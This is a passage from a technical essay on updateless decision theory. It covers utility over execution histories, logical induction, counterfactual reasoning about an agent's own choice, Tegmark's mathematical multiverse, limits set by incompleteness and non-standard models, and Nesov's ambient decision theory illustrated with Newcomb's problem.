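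A designer could avoid this by including every record that has the right format, even the one with the wrong addition. The domain would then stay the same however much anyone learned, and M alone would have to rule out the bad arithmetic. This seems better, because M is supposed to improve with thought and U isn't supposed to change. But it makes U harder to justify. If a program calls S twice on the same input, the domain includes records in which S returns 0 the first time and 1 the second. Such a record isn't a run of the program under any supposition about S, so it is unclear why someone with preferences about how the program runs should have any view of it.

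Some of the impossible histories have a natural interpretation as possible runs of a slightly different program. The second row is exactly what P would do if we replaced S with a program that always returns 0. It would even be the true history if the designer had given the agent a preference for low scores, since U is part of S. This interpretation doesn't explain the third row, because no replacement for S makes the digit odd. It also fails when P contains a rewritten copy of S, because replacing the original leaves the copy unchanged.

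Another approach is to require M's predictions to be accurate. The prediction for the output that S actually returns is accurate if it matches what happens. To judge the predictions for the other outputs, one has to specify what would have happened. One LessWrong commenter tried this on Dai's game in which two numbered copies win if they pick different letters. The commenter required M to assign probability 1 to a single result for each output, and tested its prediction for the output not chosen by keeping the other copy's actual choice fixed. The copies win the game with every M that passes this test. If copy 2 picks B, for instance, copy 1 must expect copy 2 to pick B whichever letter copy 1 picks, so copy 1 picks A.

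But the same test gives a bad result if the numbered copies play a prisoner's dilemma. Each must treat the other's action as fixed, so both defect and get $1 when they could have had $2. The test is based on the assumption that one copy's choice makes no difference to the other's, which is incompatible with UDT. The commenter also suspected that other problems would need a subtler condition.

### Logical induction

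Garrabrant and colleagues have developed much of a theory of the probabilities themselves. They treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. On day n, the reasoner sets a price pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1 and must buy or sell shares at that price.

Meanwhile, a theorem prover slowly proves sentences. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), which sets out the same theory, calls this a deductive process and defines it as a computable sequence D₁ ⊆ D₂ ⊆ D₃ ⊆ … of finite sets of sentences.

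A trader is a strategy for buying and selling on each day. It is efficiently computable if a program can write down its strategy for day n in a time that grows no faster than some power of n. We value the trader's holdings on day n under every way of labelling sentences true or false that is consistent with Dₙ. The trader exploits the market if, over all days and all such labellings, these values have a lower bound but no upper bound. The logical induction criterion is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market, and a sequence of prices that meets it is called a logical inductor.

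Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for any deductive process. Each day, their algorithm combines a growing number of traders, each with a budget, into a single firm, then finds prices at which the firm can gain at most a tiny amount from that day's trades. The total of these gains stays bounded, so neither the firm nor any trader in it can exploit the market.

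Many good properties follow from this single criterion. For example, the price of every sentence converges. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy one share at each low and sell it at each high, earning at least 20 cents per cycle without ever owning more than one share. In the limit, every provable sentence has price 1, every refutable sentence has price 0, and the prices of mutually exclusive sentences add up as probabilities should. If the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, its price converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1.

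A logical inductor also learns patterns before it can prove them. If remote digits of pi are hard to predict, it learns to assign a probability of about 10% to the claim that a given one is a 7. M needs this kind of probability for d in the two-line program.

These guarantees concern the long run, but an agent has to act on a particular day. No computable rule can give the time to wait for a price to become reliable. Suppose one gave, for any sentence and any margin, a day after which the price must stay within that margin of 1 if the sentence is provable. We could then decide whether any sentence is provable by searching at the same time for a proof and for a price outside some margin after the day given for that margin. One search would have to succeed, because the price of an unprovable sentence settles below 1. But no method can decide provability for every sentence of a theory that can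 describe all computations.

Garrabrant and colleagues list seventeen properties that people have wanted in a theory of logical uncertainty. Their algorithm has twelve of them and lacks three, including efficiency and the ability to concentrate on claims that matter for a decision. They call the other two cases "interesting but unclear". One of these is giving sensible answers to questions about impossible situations. Mathematicians asked what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false might say that there would be non-modular elliptic curves, but they won't say that everything would follow. An updateless agent needs answers of this kind for every output it doesn't choose.

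### What would follow from a choice not taken

Conditional probabilities are the obvious way to get such answers from a logical inductor. Dai thinks of the supposition as a logical statement, "S returns Y on X", and would condition a logically uncertain probability distribution on it.

This works in the two-line program while the output of S is still unknown. Suppose "S returns 0" has a price of 0.2, and "S returns 0 and the score is 0" has a price of 0.1. Dividing the second by the first gives a 50% chance that the score is 0 if S returns 0, which is right for someone who doesn't know the digit. Now suppose the theorem prover shows that S returns 1. Shares in both sentences become worthless, and their prices fall towards zero, as does the price of "S returns 0 and the score is 7". Traders can profit by pushing each of these prices down but not by keeping the ratios between them sensible,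 and in the limit the conditional probability is 0/0.

The market can also be wrong before the output is proven. A bet on what happens if S returns 1 is called off if S returns 0. If the market wrongly expects a bad result from returning 1, and the agent returns 0 because of that, the traders who caused the mistake lose nothing, so the mistake may never be corrected.

In the two-line program, the theorem prover can prevent this by deriving "if S returns 1, the score is 3 or 4" from the second line, without running S. For a program that contains a long and complicated predictor, the corresponding derivation might take longer than running S. Once the prover has run S, it can derive any conditional that assumes S returns a different output, because the "if" part is false. Versions of UDT that replace M with a search for proofs have the same problem.

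One could make the agent's choice slightly random so that no output has probability zero, but Soares and Fallenstein explain why this is unsatisfactory. Suppose an agent almost always takes a bad action and takes the best one only when cosmic rays hit its hardware. If it supposes that it takes the best action, it should conclude that the rays have damaged it and pay to have itself reset. The conditional probability is now defined, but it describes what happens when the agent malfunctions rather than what would happen if it chose well.

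### Mathematical facts that the agent might ignore

In Dai's program for the counterfactual mugging, the coin's probability of one half is part of U, which never changes. Now suppose Omega uses the 87,653rd digit of pi instead of the coin. It asks for $100 if the digit is odd, and pays $10,000 if the digit is even and Omega predicts that the agent would have paid the $100. There is only one world program, which computes the digit and takes one of two branches. The probability of one half is now part of M, which changes as the agent thinks.

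Before the agent computes the digit, paying is worth $4,950, as it was with the coin. Once the agent has proved that the digit is odd, M assigns the other branch a probability of zero. The agent then refuses to pay, because Dai's agent updates on mathematics even though it doesn't update on observations.

It isn't obvious what Omega predicts in this version. Suppose that, if the digit is even, Omega checks what S would return on the message "the digit is odd, please pay". An agent that can compute the digit would notice that the message was false, infer that it was inside Omega's prediction, and agree to pay at no cost. If the digit was odd, it would refuse. This policy is worth 0.5 · 10,000 = $5,000, more than always paying. To prevent this, Omega would have to predict what the agent would do if it had correctly calculated that the digit was odd. That calculation is impossible if the digit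 is even, so Omega would need a mathematical intuition of its own. Nesov's coin avoids this problem because the agent can't work out how it landed by thinking.

The case for ignoring the digit is the same as the case for paying in the original problem. A programmer who hadn't computed the digit would want the agent to pay. Soares and Fallenstein also describe a game, due to Slepnev, in which knowing more about a computation leaves a player worse off. A human and an agent that can simulate her each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers sum to 10 or less, each player gets that many dollars, and otherwise both get nothing. The human expects the agent to predict her, so she writes 9. The agent sees the 9 in its simulation and can do no better than write 1. If it had decided to write 5 whatever the simulation showed, a human who knew this would have written 5 as well. But if she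 didn't know and wrote 9, neither player would get anything.

The case against paying is stronger than it was for the coin. Someone who thinks that all possible worlds are real can care about the worlds where a coin landed heads. But no possible world has a different digit of pi, so there is nobody to receive the $10,000. We can still interpret the probability of one half as the programmer's belief when writing the code. But a programmer who had already found that the digit was odd would have written an agent that refuses. On this interpretation, whether the agent should pay depends on how much arithmetic the programmer happened to do beforehand.

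An agent can't ignore all of mathematics either, because it needs mathematics to work out the consequences of its choice. Without it, the agent couldn't tell that returning 1 raises the score in the two-line program. One compromise is to choose a policy using a logical inductor's prices from some fixed day, and to treat anything proved later as an observation that the policy takes as input. The policy could then be to pay even after proving that the digit is odd. If the day is too early, the prices may be inaccurate, and the agent may not see that Omega's prediction depends on its choice. If the day is too late, the prices already reflect the digit's value. There is no obvious principle for choosing the day, and whether the agent pays could depend on the order in which a theorem prover happens to find its proofs.

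### Averaging as a placeholder

Even if M's probabilities were perfect, the agent would still need a rule for combining them with U. Dai used expected utility, which he called a "temporary placeholder", and the usual arguments for it don't carry over easily to mathematical uncertainty.

One of these is the Dutch book argument, that people are irrational if a bookmaker can sell them a set of bets certain to lose money. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the bookmaker only needs to know a logical fact that the customer doesn't. By that standard, everyone who hasn't worked out all of logic is irrational. The logical induction criterion is a weaker requirement, because it only covers traders with limited computing time. It supports treating the market's prices as probabilities, but it doesn't show that an agent should average utilities, because the traders' profits are in money.

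Another argument relies on the Independence axiom, which von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem needs to derive expected utility. The axiom requires people choosing between two lotteries to ignore whatever the lotteries have in common. *On The Independence Axiom*, a LessWrong post from 2026, argues that an agent can reject the axiom without becoming exploitable. It discusses a 1988 result by Peter Hammond, who showed that Independence follows if agents carry out the plans they make and if, at each point, their choices depend only on what is still possible. But carrying out one's plans is enough to prevent the usual series of losing trades, so an agent that always does so can drop the second condition, and Independence with it.

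A defender of UDT can't use Hammond's argument, because an updateless agent doesn't meet his second condition. When the agent pays Omega after seeing tails, it acts for the sake of a payoff that is no longer possible. The post quotes a 2022 comment in which Garrabrant called expected utility maximisation a mistake. He said that every argument for utility he knew of assumes that, once you observe something, you stop caring about worlds where the observation went differently.

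These points remove a reason to average, but they don't show that averaging is wrong. The post treats updating and Independence as formally the same thing, yet the agent that pays Omega has given up updating and still chooses the policy with the highest expected utility. The post's preferred replacement is to maximise the long-run growth rate of wealth. This makes sense for someone who bets repeatedly and reinvests the winnings, but it doesn't help with a single digit of pi that affects a single decision.

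Dai's formula also treats the two kinds of uncertainty differently. The post defends a common pattern of choices known as the Allais paradox. Suppose a number from 00 to 99 determines a prize:

| Option | €5 million | €1 million | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 100 numbers | – |
| B | 10 numbers | 89 numbers | 1 number |
| C | – | 11 numbers | 89 numbers |
| D | 10 numbers | – | 90 numbers |

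Most people prefer A to B, because A is certain, but they prefer D to C. This violates Independence, because the second pair is just the first with €1 million taken away from the same 89 numbers in both options, which shouldn't affect the choice between them.

If a physical draw picks the number, Dai's agent can have these preferences. There are a hundred world programs, one for each number, and U can rank the four lists of a hundred prizes in any order. But suppose the number consists of two remote digits of pi. There is then one world program, and the agent has to average over M. If U depends only on the prize, preferring A to B requires

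0.11 · U(€1 million) > 0.10 · U(€5 million) + 0.01 · U(nothing),

and preferring D to C requires the opposite. The formula lets an agent violate Independence when it is uncertain about a draw, and forbids this when it is uncertain about pi, even though the odds are the same. It is hard to see what would justify the difference.

A designer could get around this because a history also records what the agent chose. U could rank winning nothing after turning down a guaranteed million below winning nothing after choosing D. *On The Independence Axiom* objects that one can explain away any violation in this way, so the axiom would no longer rule anything out. Thoma had the same worry about very fine domains, and complete execution histories are among the finest.

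## Preferences over all of mathematics, stated as sentences

A list of world programs covers only the worlds its designer thought to include. The third example in *Towards a New Decision Theory* removes this limit by giving the agent preferences over every mathematical structure, "perhaps represented by" a utility function on conjunctions of sentences (sentences joined by "and") in a formal set theory. The agent would try to optimise all of mathematics, or at least the parts that depend logically on its decisions and that it can reason or form intuitions about.

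The idea of caring about every structure comes from the physicist Max Tegmark. A mathematical structure is a set of abstract objects with relations between them. *The Mathematical Universe* (Tegmark 2007) gives a small example with two objects, 0 and 1, and a kind of addition in which 1 + 1 = 0. The rules for adding even and odd numbers describe the same structure, with "even" in place of 0 and "odd" in place of 1, because only the relations count. Tegmark thinks that our universe is also a mathematical structure, though a much larger one, and that all the others exist physically too. He calls the whole collection the Level IV multiverse. His Levels I to III are distant regions of our own space, regions with different physical constants, and the branches of quantum mechanics.

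Tegmark's main motivation is John Wheeler's question of why these particular equations describe the world and not others. If only some mathematical structures existed physically, something would have to explain why. Tegmark proposes that all of them exist physically, which removes the need for such an explanation.

### Why start with everything

Dai suggests Level IV as the default for a general decision theory. He argues that we can't rule out Tegmark's hypothesis, and that we might also have direct preferences about mathematical structures, whether or not they exist physically. A domain that is too large also does less harm than one that is too small, because most of a large domain can have no effect on utility.

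Dai later added an argument from simplicity. A collection can be easier to describe than its members, as Tegmark illustrates with whole numbers. A typical number with a thousand binary digits takes about a thousand bits to specify, but a short program can print every whole number in turn. Similarly, "all structures exist" is a short hypothesis, while a description of our universe alone might be long. Dai concludes that anyone who favours simple hypotheses must give Level IV a non-negligible probability, and so needs a decision theory that can handle it.

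A doctoral student in algorithmic information theory, the study of how short a program can be and still describe something, disputed this. The student objected that you can't predict your observations from the short hypothesis without also specifying which universe you are in, which takes roughly as many bits as the hypothesis saved. The student also thought it circular to call the multiverse simple because a short program generates it, since this assumes that program length is the right measure of simplicity. Dai replied that any measure of simplicity that doesn't penalise size would give the same result. The student still gave such hypotheses a probability of about a third, but expected a superintelligent AI to discover that taking them seriously was a philosophical mistake.

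The objection is good if the aim is to predict observations, and Tegmark accepts that most of the information goes into specifying which universe we are in. It is weaker against a choice of the utility function's domain, because an updateless agent states its preferences about all the worlds together and doesn't have to specify its own location first. Even the student's one in three would be enough for Dai's purpose.

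Including every mathematical structure still leaves open how much each one counts. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *This review of Max Tegmark’s book also occurs infinitely often*, asks what fraction of the mathematical multiverse consists of worlds containing nothing but a single cube. To answer by adding up weights for all the programs that generate a cube, one would first have to choose a programming language, decide whether a cube needs faces or only corners and edges, and decide whether two programs for the same cube describe one universe or two. Aaronson complains that Tegmark's hypothesis predicts nothing without such a measure. An agent that cares about the inhabitants of every structure also needs a measure, although it can treat the weights as part of its values.

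### Complete theories as points

The usual formal set theory is ZFC (Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice). Its language has one basic relation, "is a member of", plus logical vocabulary such as "and", "not" and "for all". Mathematicians can build nearly every familiar mathematical object out of sets. For example, 0 is the empty set, and 1 is the set whose only member is 0. Sets can also represent programs and their runs, so "P₁ runs as in E₁" is a sentence of set theory. The conjunction "P₁ runs as in E₁ and P₂ runs as in E₂" corresponds to the list ⟨E₁, E₂⟩ in Dai's original design. The new domain therefore includes the old one as long as the list of programs is finite. This condition is needed because each sentence has finite length.

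Unlike lists of histories, conjunctions overlap. If φ and ψ are both true, so is "φ and ψ", so an agent that added up probability times utility over all conjunctions would count the same facts repeatedly. The agent needs a set of alternatives of which exactly one is true.

Complete consistent extensions of ZFC meet this requirement. Such an extension is a set T of sentences that contains all the axioms, from which no contradiction follows, and which contains either φ or "not φ" for every sentence φ in the language. It is a full set of answers to every question that one can ask about sets. Let Ω be the set of all these extensions, and think of each as a point. Each sentence then corresponds to a set of points,

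[φ] = {T in Ω : φ is in T}.

["φ and ψ"] is the intersection of [φ] and [ψ], and ["not φ"] is the complement of [φ] in Ω. If ZFC proves φ, then [φ] is all of Ω. Each point describes all of mathematics rather than a single structure, which suits Level IV, where every structure exists and the agent can only affect which facts hold about them.

*On the foundations of logic and probability, II. Modal probability spaces* (2026) shows that in sentential logic, any consistent assignment of probabilities to sentences is equivalent to a probability distribution over a space of points. Sentential logic considers only how "and", "or" and "not" combine sentences. For languages with "for all" and "there is", *Probability Distributions Over Possible Worlds* (2013) cites the logician Haim Gaifman's result that one can give every sentence a probability in such a way that if ψ follows from φ, then ψ is at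 least as probable as φ.

Now suppose that u gives each point a utility and μ is a probability distribution over the points. If μ(φ) is above zero, the natural utility for φ is the average of u over the points in [φ], weighted by μ. Then for any other sentence ψ,

U(φ) = μ(ψ | φ) · U(φ and ψ) + μ(not ψ | φ) · U(φ and not ψ).

For example, if "φ and ψ" has utility 10 and "φ and not ψ" has utility 0, then φ has utility 9 if ψ has a 90% chance given φ, and utility 1 if ψ has a 10% chance. Jeffrey's theory uses the same rule for propositions. A utility function on finite conjunctions therefore includes a probability distribution that the designer has to choose. According to *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012), what we know seldom settles the probability of every sentence, so the choice needs another principle, such as adding the least information. It seems cleaner to define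 utility on the points alone and leave all the probabilities to the mathematical intuition M.

A function of this type is easy to construct. We can list all the sentences as φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, give each φᵢ a value vᵢ between 0 and 1, and let u(T) be the sum of vᵢ/2ⁱ over the sentences that T contains. Then u(T) is always between 0 and 1. To calculate it to within a millionth, the agent only needs to know which of the first twenty sentences are in T.

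But Ω lacks the points that an agent needs to make decisions. ZFC proves the result of every program that finishes. If S in fact returns 1 on the input "go", then every point contains "S returns 1 on 'go'" and no point contains "S returns 0 on 'go'", so the agent has nothing to compare its actual choice with. Dai's lists of histories avoided this problem by including impossible runs. Ω could include them too if T only had to respect "and", "or" and "not" and contain the theorems the agent has proved so far, like the labellings in logical induction. But the domain would then shrink whenever the agent proved something, as McAllister's does.

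Mathematical logic raises further obstacles, which would remain even for a spectator who had preferences about mathematics but no decisions to make.

### Every finite description leaves something open

By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, if a theory is consistent, includes basic arithmetic, and has axioms that a program can list, then the theory neither proves nor refutes some sentence in its language.

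If φ is consistent with ZFC, the theorem also applies to ZFC plus φ. That theory leaves some sentence ψ undecided, and ψ splits [φ] into two parts that each contain at least one point. Each part splits again in the same way, without end, so [φ] contains uncountably many points. No finite conjunction or list of axioms that a program could print picks out a single point.

Moving to a higher system with stronger axioms can settle the open sentences, but that system has open sentences of its own. *The Level I Multiverse is not the same as the Level III* (2017) refers to a footnote in which Gödel explained this.

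This doesn't stop an agent from having preferences, because u might depend on only a few sentences. But ZFC could leave some of those sentences open. One example is the continuum hypothesis, the claim that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. In the discussion under *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, Dai suggests treating it as one more case of logical uncertainty. He compares it to P = NP, the unsolved question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. He says that might turn out to be unprovable either way, but an agent would still have to decide whether to spend effort looking for a fast method. The comparison is imperfect because anyone who found a fast method could use it, while it's hard to think of anything one could do differently if the continuum hypothesis were true.

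### A program that halts after a non-standard number of steps

Let p be a program that searches all proofs in ZFC and halts if it finds a contradiction. Suppose an agent wants p never to halt, so that u is 1 at points containing "p never halts" and 0 at points containing "p halts". Nearly all mathematicians believe that ZFC is consistent, in which case p runs forever. But Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that ZFC, if consistent, can't prove its own consistency. It therefore can't prove that p never halts, so some points contain "p halts".

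To see what such a point describes, consider a model of it, which is a structure in which all of its sentences are true. Every consistent theory has one. For each ordinary number n, ZFC proves that p has not halted by step n, because one can run p for n steps and check. In the model, therefore, p doesn't halt at step 1, at step 2, or at any other ordinary step. Yet the model contains a step N at which p halts, so N must be greater than every ordinary number. The model's "whole numbers" include extra elements that one can never reach by counting up from zero:

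0, 1, 2, 3, … … N − 2, N − 1, N, N + 1, …

Logicians call N a non-standard number. Everything that ZFC proves about all whole numbers is true of N. The model also contains an object that satisfies the definition of a complete run of p, in which each step follows from the one before. Viewed from outside the model, this run has infinitely many steps.

The agent gives this point a utility of 0, which isn't what the designer intended, since nobody running p would ever see it stop. The designer would like to specify that only ordinary numbers of steps count, but the language can't express this. Suppose that, in the model, some formula were true of the ordinary numbers and no others. It would be true of 0, and whenever it was true of a number, it would be true of the next one. By induction, which ZFC proves, it would then be true of every number in the model, including N, which isn't ordinary.

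This can affect what the agent does. Suppose it must run one of two programs, p or q, and gets a utility of 1 if that program never halts and 0 if it does. ZFC proves that q, a simple loop, never halts, but running q subtracts 0.05 from the agent's utility. If M gives "p halts" a probability of 0.1, running p has an expected utility of 0.9 and running q has 0.95, so the agent runs q. But all of that 0.1 belongs to non-standard points, because if p really halted, ZFC would be inconsistent and Ω would be empty.

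Further thought might not change the agent's mind. Since the axioms don't settle "p halts", its price in a logical inductor doesn't converge to zero, and the agent keeps paying as long as that price is above 0.05. One defense of the agent is that a cautious person might also doubt whether ZFC is consistent, and pay for q because of that doubt. With the looser labellings instead of Ω, the agent can have this doubt too. But it still can't distinguish p really halting from p halting only after a non-standard number of steps, because the sentence "p halts" covers both.

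The designer could add "ZFC is consistent" as an axiom, which removes the points where p halts, but the same problem then arises for a program that looks for contradictions in the stronger theory. Gaifman's condition is a more general remedy. Here it requires the probability that p halts to equal the limit, as n grows, of the probability that p halts within n steps. Those probabilities are all zero, so "p halts" also gets zero. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* constructs a distribution that satisfies Gaifman's condition. However, any distribution that satisfies it for all statements about whole numbers must give probability 1 to the true ones and 0 to the false ones. No program can compute such a distribution, because it could then be used to decide whether any given program halts.

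### Different structures that satisfy the same sentences

Non-standard numbers arise at points the designer would like to exclude, but even the points the designer wants to keep do not each describe a unique structure. According to the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, if a theory in a language with countably many symbols has an infinite model, it has a model of every infinite size. The language of set theory has countably many symbols, so each point in Ω has models of every infinite size. All the models of one point satisfy the same sentences, so u must give them all the same value.

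One of these models is countable, which means one could number its objects 1, 2, 3 and so on without leaving any out. This doesn't contradict ZFC's theorem that some sets are too large to number in this way, because the model itself doesn't contain the numbering.

Tegmark treats two structures as the same if they are isomorphic, meaning that their objects can be matched one to one in a way that preserves all the relations. Models of different sizes are never isomorphic, so on his hypothesis they are different universes, but an agent whose utility function takes sentences can't prefer one to another. *Probability Distributions Over Possible Worlds* notes that this difficulty doesn't arise in propositional logic, where possible worlds and models correspond neatly. It doesn't arise for finite structures either, because a single sentence can state how many objects there are and which relations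 hold between them, as one could for Tegmark's two-object addition table.

The designer could try a stronger language, such as second-order logic, where "for all" can range over every collection of objects as well as over the objects themselves. Second-order axioms can describe the whole numbers so precisely that all the models are isomorphic, which rules out N. But no proof system covers everything that follows from second-order axioms, so M would have to guess at consequences it could never derive. As a commenter on *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* points out, the continuum hypothesis has a definite truth value in second-order ZFC, but none of the proposed deductive systems can prove or disprove it. Second-order set theory also doesn't single out one model, because its axioms leave open how far the series of ever larger sets continues.

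### No set of all structures

The designer can't replace sentences with a utility function defined directly on all structures, because a function in ZFC must have a set as its domain and there is no set of all structures. By Cantor's theorem, every set has more subsets than members. A set of all sets would have all its subsets among its members, so it can't exist. Every set counts as a structure with no relations, so there is no set of all structures either. Counting isomorphic structures only once doesn't help, because sets have no largest size.

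Some theories allow collections too large to be sets, known as proper classes, and one could define utility on a proper class of structures. But the agent would then have no preferences about structures whose objects are proper classes.

In *Parallel Universes*, Tegmark claims that there can be no Level V, because an ensemble of mathematical structures is just another mathematical structure. This is true of any finite number of structures, since one can combine two by pooling their objects and adding no relations between the two groups, as he explains in *The Mathematical Universe*. But it can't be true of all structures at once, because the combined structure would have to be larger than every structure, including itself.

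In the 2007 paper, Tegmark suggests that only computable and decidable structures exist. Each has a finite bit string that encodes it, so they do form a set. In *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions*, Kosoy considers it "not even remotely clear" how to define the collection of all mathematical models, and uses infinite bit sequences instead.

Dai's sentences also avoid the problem. The language has only countably many sentences, and each point of Ω is a set of sentences, so Ω is a set with at most as many members as there are real numbers. Ω is this small because structures that satisfy the same sentences correspond to the same point. If a designer wants the utility function to distinguish between all such structures, its domain can no longer be a set.

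### Truth in a language, and devices that decide it

Tarski's theorem on the undefinability of truth shows that a language that can express basic arithmetic has no formula that is true of exactly its own true sentences. Given such a formula, one could construct a sentence L equivalent to "L is not true", so L would be true if and only if it was not true.

Dai has used this theorem to argue that no formal language seems to cover everything we might have beliefs or preferences about. Earlier, in *is induction unformalizable?*, Dai (2005) had proposed weighting objects by how briefly one can describe them in set theory. If the alphabet has n symbols, each description of length l adds n⁻ˡ to the weight of the object it describes. With ten symbols, for instance, a description five symbols long adds 1/100,000. This gives some weight to many objects that no program can compute. But a device that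 correctly decides whether any given sentence of set theory is true gets zero weight, because by Tarski's theorem it has no finite description in set theory.

*Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* gives a more general version. (Solomonoff induction is a method of prediction that favours hypotheses with short programs.) Suppose aliens claim to have a device that decides the truth of every sentence in some language. Most of us would think this very unlikely but not impossible. A reasoner that can only consider hypotheses expressible in that language gives the claim a probability of zero, and no number of correct answers from the device can raise it. A richer language can describe the device, but it can't define its own truth either, so the same argument applies to it.

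The same reasoning works for preferences. Suppose you want your descendants to own a device that decides the truth of every sentence of set theory. For any particular sentence φ, set theory can express "the device answers yes to φ if and only if φ". There are infinitely many such sentences, and no finite conjunction includes them all. A utility function on points could reward the points that contain all of them, but if set theory can define what the device answers, Tarski's argument shows that there are no such points.

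One could add a symbol for the device to the language. Some complete theories in the larger language make the device right about every sentence of the original language. But a device that is also right about sentences containing the new symbol would require another symbol, and so on. Dai accepts that every part of mathematics he cares about may fit into some formal theory, but he thinks no single theory can express all of it.

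Dai's second argument is based on Berry's paradox. Take any probability distribution P, and consider the smallest number whose probability under P is below some astronomically small threshold. That phrase is a short description of the number, so a distribution that favours short descriptions ought to give the number a higher probability. One reader objected that the phrase provides no way to compute the number. Dai answered that we can't be sure physics forbids a device that would find it. For his set-theoretic weights, the paradox leads back to Tarski's theorem. Defining in set theory which object each description picks out would also define truth, which the theorem rules out, so neither the weights nor the number can be defined in set theory.

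Yudkowsky gave a different reply in the discussion thread *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution* (2009). In his view, Solomonoff's method is meant to predict as well as any computable method, and it doesn't assume that the universe is computable. Those computable methods include the reasoning of people who talk about uncomputable things, provided that their reasoning is computable. An agent using Solomonoff's method would therefore come to trust the aliens' device about as readily as we would.

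This answer works well for beliefs but less well for preferences. Two devices might agree on every question anyone ever asks, even though one would have been wrong about a question nobody asked. An agent can predict both devices equally well without being able to represent this difference, and a person might care about it. Dai's dispute with Kosoy over uncomputable universes is partly about whether such differences matter. If they do, a designer who chooses ZFC, or any other language, permanently limits what the agent can care about, because the agent's utility function doesn't change when it later learns of a richer language.

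## One number defined by axioms

A utility function on lists of histories has to rate runs that can't happen, and the agent needs an unspecified mathematical intuition to connect those runs with its choice. In 2010, Nesov proposed a version of UDT meant to avoid both problems, which he called ambient decision theory. The agent has a definition of a single number, its actual utility, and uses ordinary proofs to find out how that number depends on what it does. The theory builds on an algorithm by Slepnev, which is easiest to follow in Newcomb's problem.

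### Newcomb's problem as a program

A reliable predictor sets out two boxes. The small one holds $1,000. The large one holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expects the player to take only the large box, and nothing otherwise. The player may take the large box alone or both boxes. As *Newcomb's Paradox* (2012) explains, evidential decision theorists take only the large box, because someone who does so can expect to find the million in it. Causal decision theorists take both, because the predictor has already filled the boxes and the player's choice cannot change their contents.

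In *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, Slepnev turns the story into a world program, which I write here in three lines. The decision algorithm, "agent", returns 1 to take one box and 2 to take both.

1. Put 1,000 in the small box.
2. Run agent. Put 0 in the large box if it returns 2, and 1,000,000 otherwise.
3. Run agent again. Return the contents of the large box, plus those of the small box if agent returns 2.

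Line 2 is the prediction and line 3 is the choice. The agent has the source code of both programs, and its task is to make the world program return as high a number as possible.

Slepnev's agent searches all proofs up to some maximum length for theorems of the form "if agent returns a, the world program returns u". It then returns the a with the highest u it has found. Two such theorems have short proofs. If agent returns 1, line 2 puts 1,000,000 in the large box and line 3 adds nothing, so the result is 1,000,000. If agent returns 2, line 2 puts nothing in the large box and line 3 adds 1,000, so the result is 1,000. Neither proof requires examining agent's code. The agent returns 1 and gets the million.

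But if the agent returns 1, "if agent returns 2, the world program returns 2,000,000" is also true, because its "if" part is false. The agent still can't prove this statement, as long as arithmetic proves only truths. Slepnev's reason is that the agent returns the a in the theorem with the highest u, which makes that theorem's "if" part true. If the agent had proved the statement, it would have returned 2, and the world program would have returned 1,000, making the statement false.

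One reader asked why the agent couldn't use this argument to prove that it won't return 2, and then derive anything at all from the supposition that it will. The same reader realized that the agent can't do this because the argument assumes arithmetic is consistent, which arithmetic can't prove. Following the agent's run from start to finish would also prove that it returns 1, but that proof has to cover the entire search, so the search doesn't reach it.

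### Control without a control variable

Engineers usually state a control problem with a variable that one can set and a formula for how the result depends on it. The world program has no such variable, since it takes no inputs and its code fixes its result. In *Controlling Constant Programs*, Nesov argues that treating the calls to agent as the variable is a mistake. He replaces the call in line 2 with a call to agent2, a differently written program that always returns the same number as agent. A causal decision theorist would vary only the remaining call and reason that the prediction stays fixed, so returning 2 adds $1,000 whatever the large box contains. An agent that can prove that the two programs always agree still proves the same two theorems as before, and takes one box.

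Nesov also replaces the call in line 3, so that the agent's own code appears nowhere in the world program. The agent still controls the result if it can prove that its code is equivalent to the programs that do appear. He calls this ambient control, because the agent may influence the result from anywhere and has to work out where. The theorems that link an action to a result are "moral arguments", since proving one can justify taking the action.

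Nesov concludes that defining the utility of the actual environment is enough, and that nobody needs to specify the utility of worlds that don't exist. For example, the agent in Newcomb's problem can prove that taking both boxes would leave it with $1,000, even though no designer has specified the utility of that impossible run.

### Preference as the definition of a number

A month later, Nesov removed the requirement that the world be a program. His more general construction has four parts:

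- a background theory T in first-order logic, such as ZFC or Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for the whole numbers);
- a constant A, the actual action, with axioms that define it;
- a constant U, the actual utility, with axioms that define it;
- a set of possible actions and a set of possible utilities, written as explicit expressions such as "1" and "1,000,000".

A moral argument is a theorem of the form [A = x ⇒ U = u], where x is a possible action and u a possible utility. The agent collects moral arguments until its time runs out, then performs the action x that they pair with the highest u.

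The axiom for A comes from the agent's program. For any program that finishes, one can write a formula w(x) that T proves when x is the program's output and refutes when x is any other number. The axiom is w(A). If the agent returns 1, T proves A = 1, but the agent must not find that proof before it acts. The agent needs the explicit list of actions because it cannot carry out the instruction "perform A". A only describes its choice, and [A = A ⇒ U = U] is true but does not help it choose.

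The construction originally had a constant for the actual outcome, and that outcome could be any mathematical structure, including an infinite set. The agent uses outcomes only to rank moral arguments, so Nesov replaced outcomes with utilities. He calls the axioms that define U the agent's "preference".

A preference in this sense isn't a function, so it has no domain. For an agent that takes one box, U is the number 1,000,000. Nesov stresses that the axioms' definition of the number matters, not the number itself. The definitions "U is what the world program returns" and "U is 1,000,000" give the same number if the agent takes one box. The first gives the agent a reason to take one box, but with the second the agent proves that U is 1,000,000 whatever it does, so it has no reason to prefer either action.

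The agent also discovers its possible worlds instead of starting with them. Nesov defines them as the outcomes that occur in the moral arguments the agent has proved. The set of possible outcomes might be all the whole numbers, but in Newcomb's problem the agent finds only two possible worlds, 1,000,000 and 1,000.

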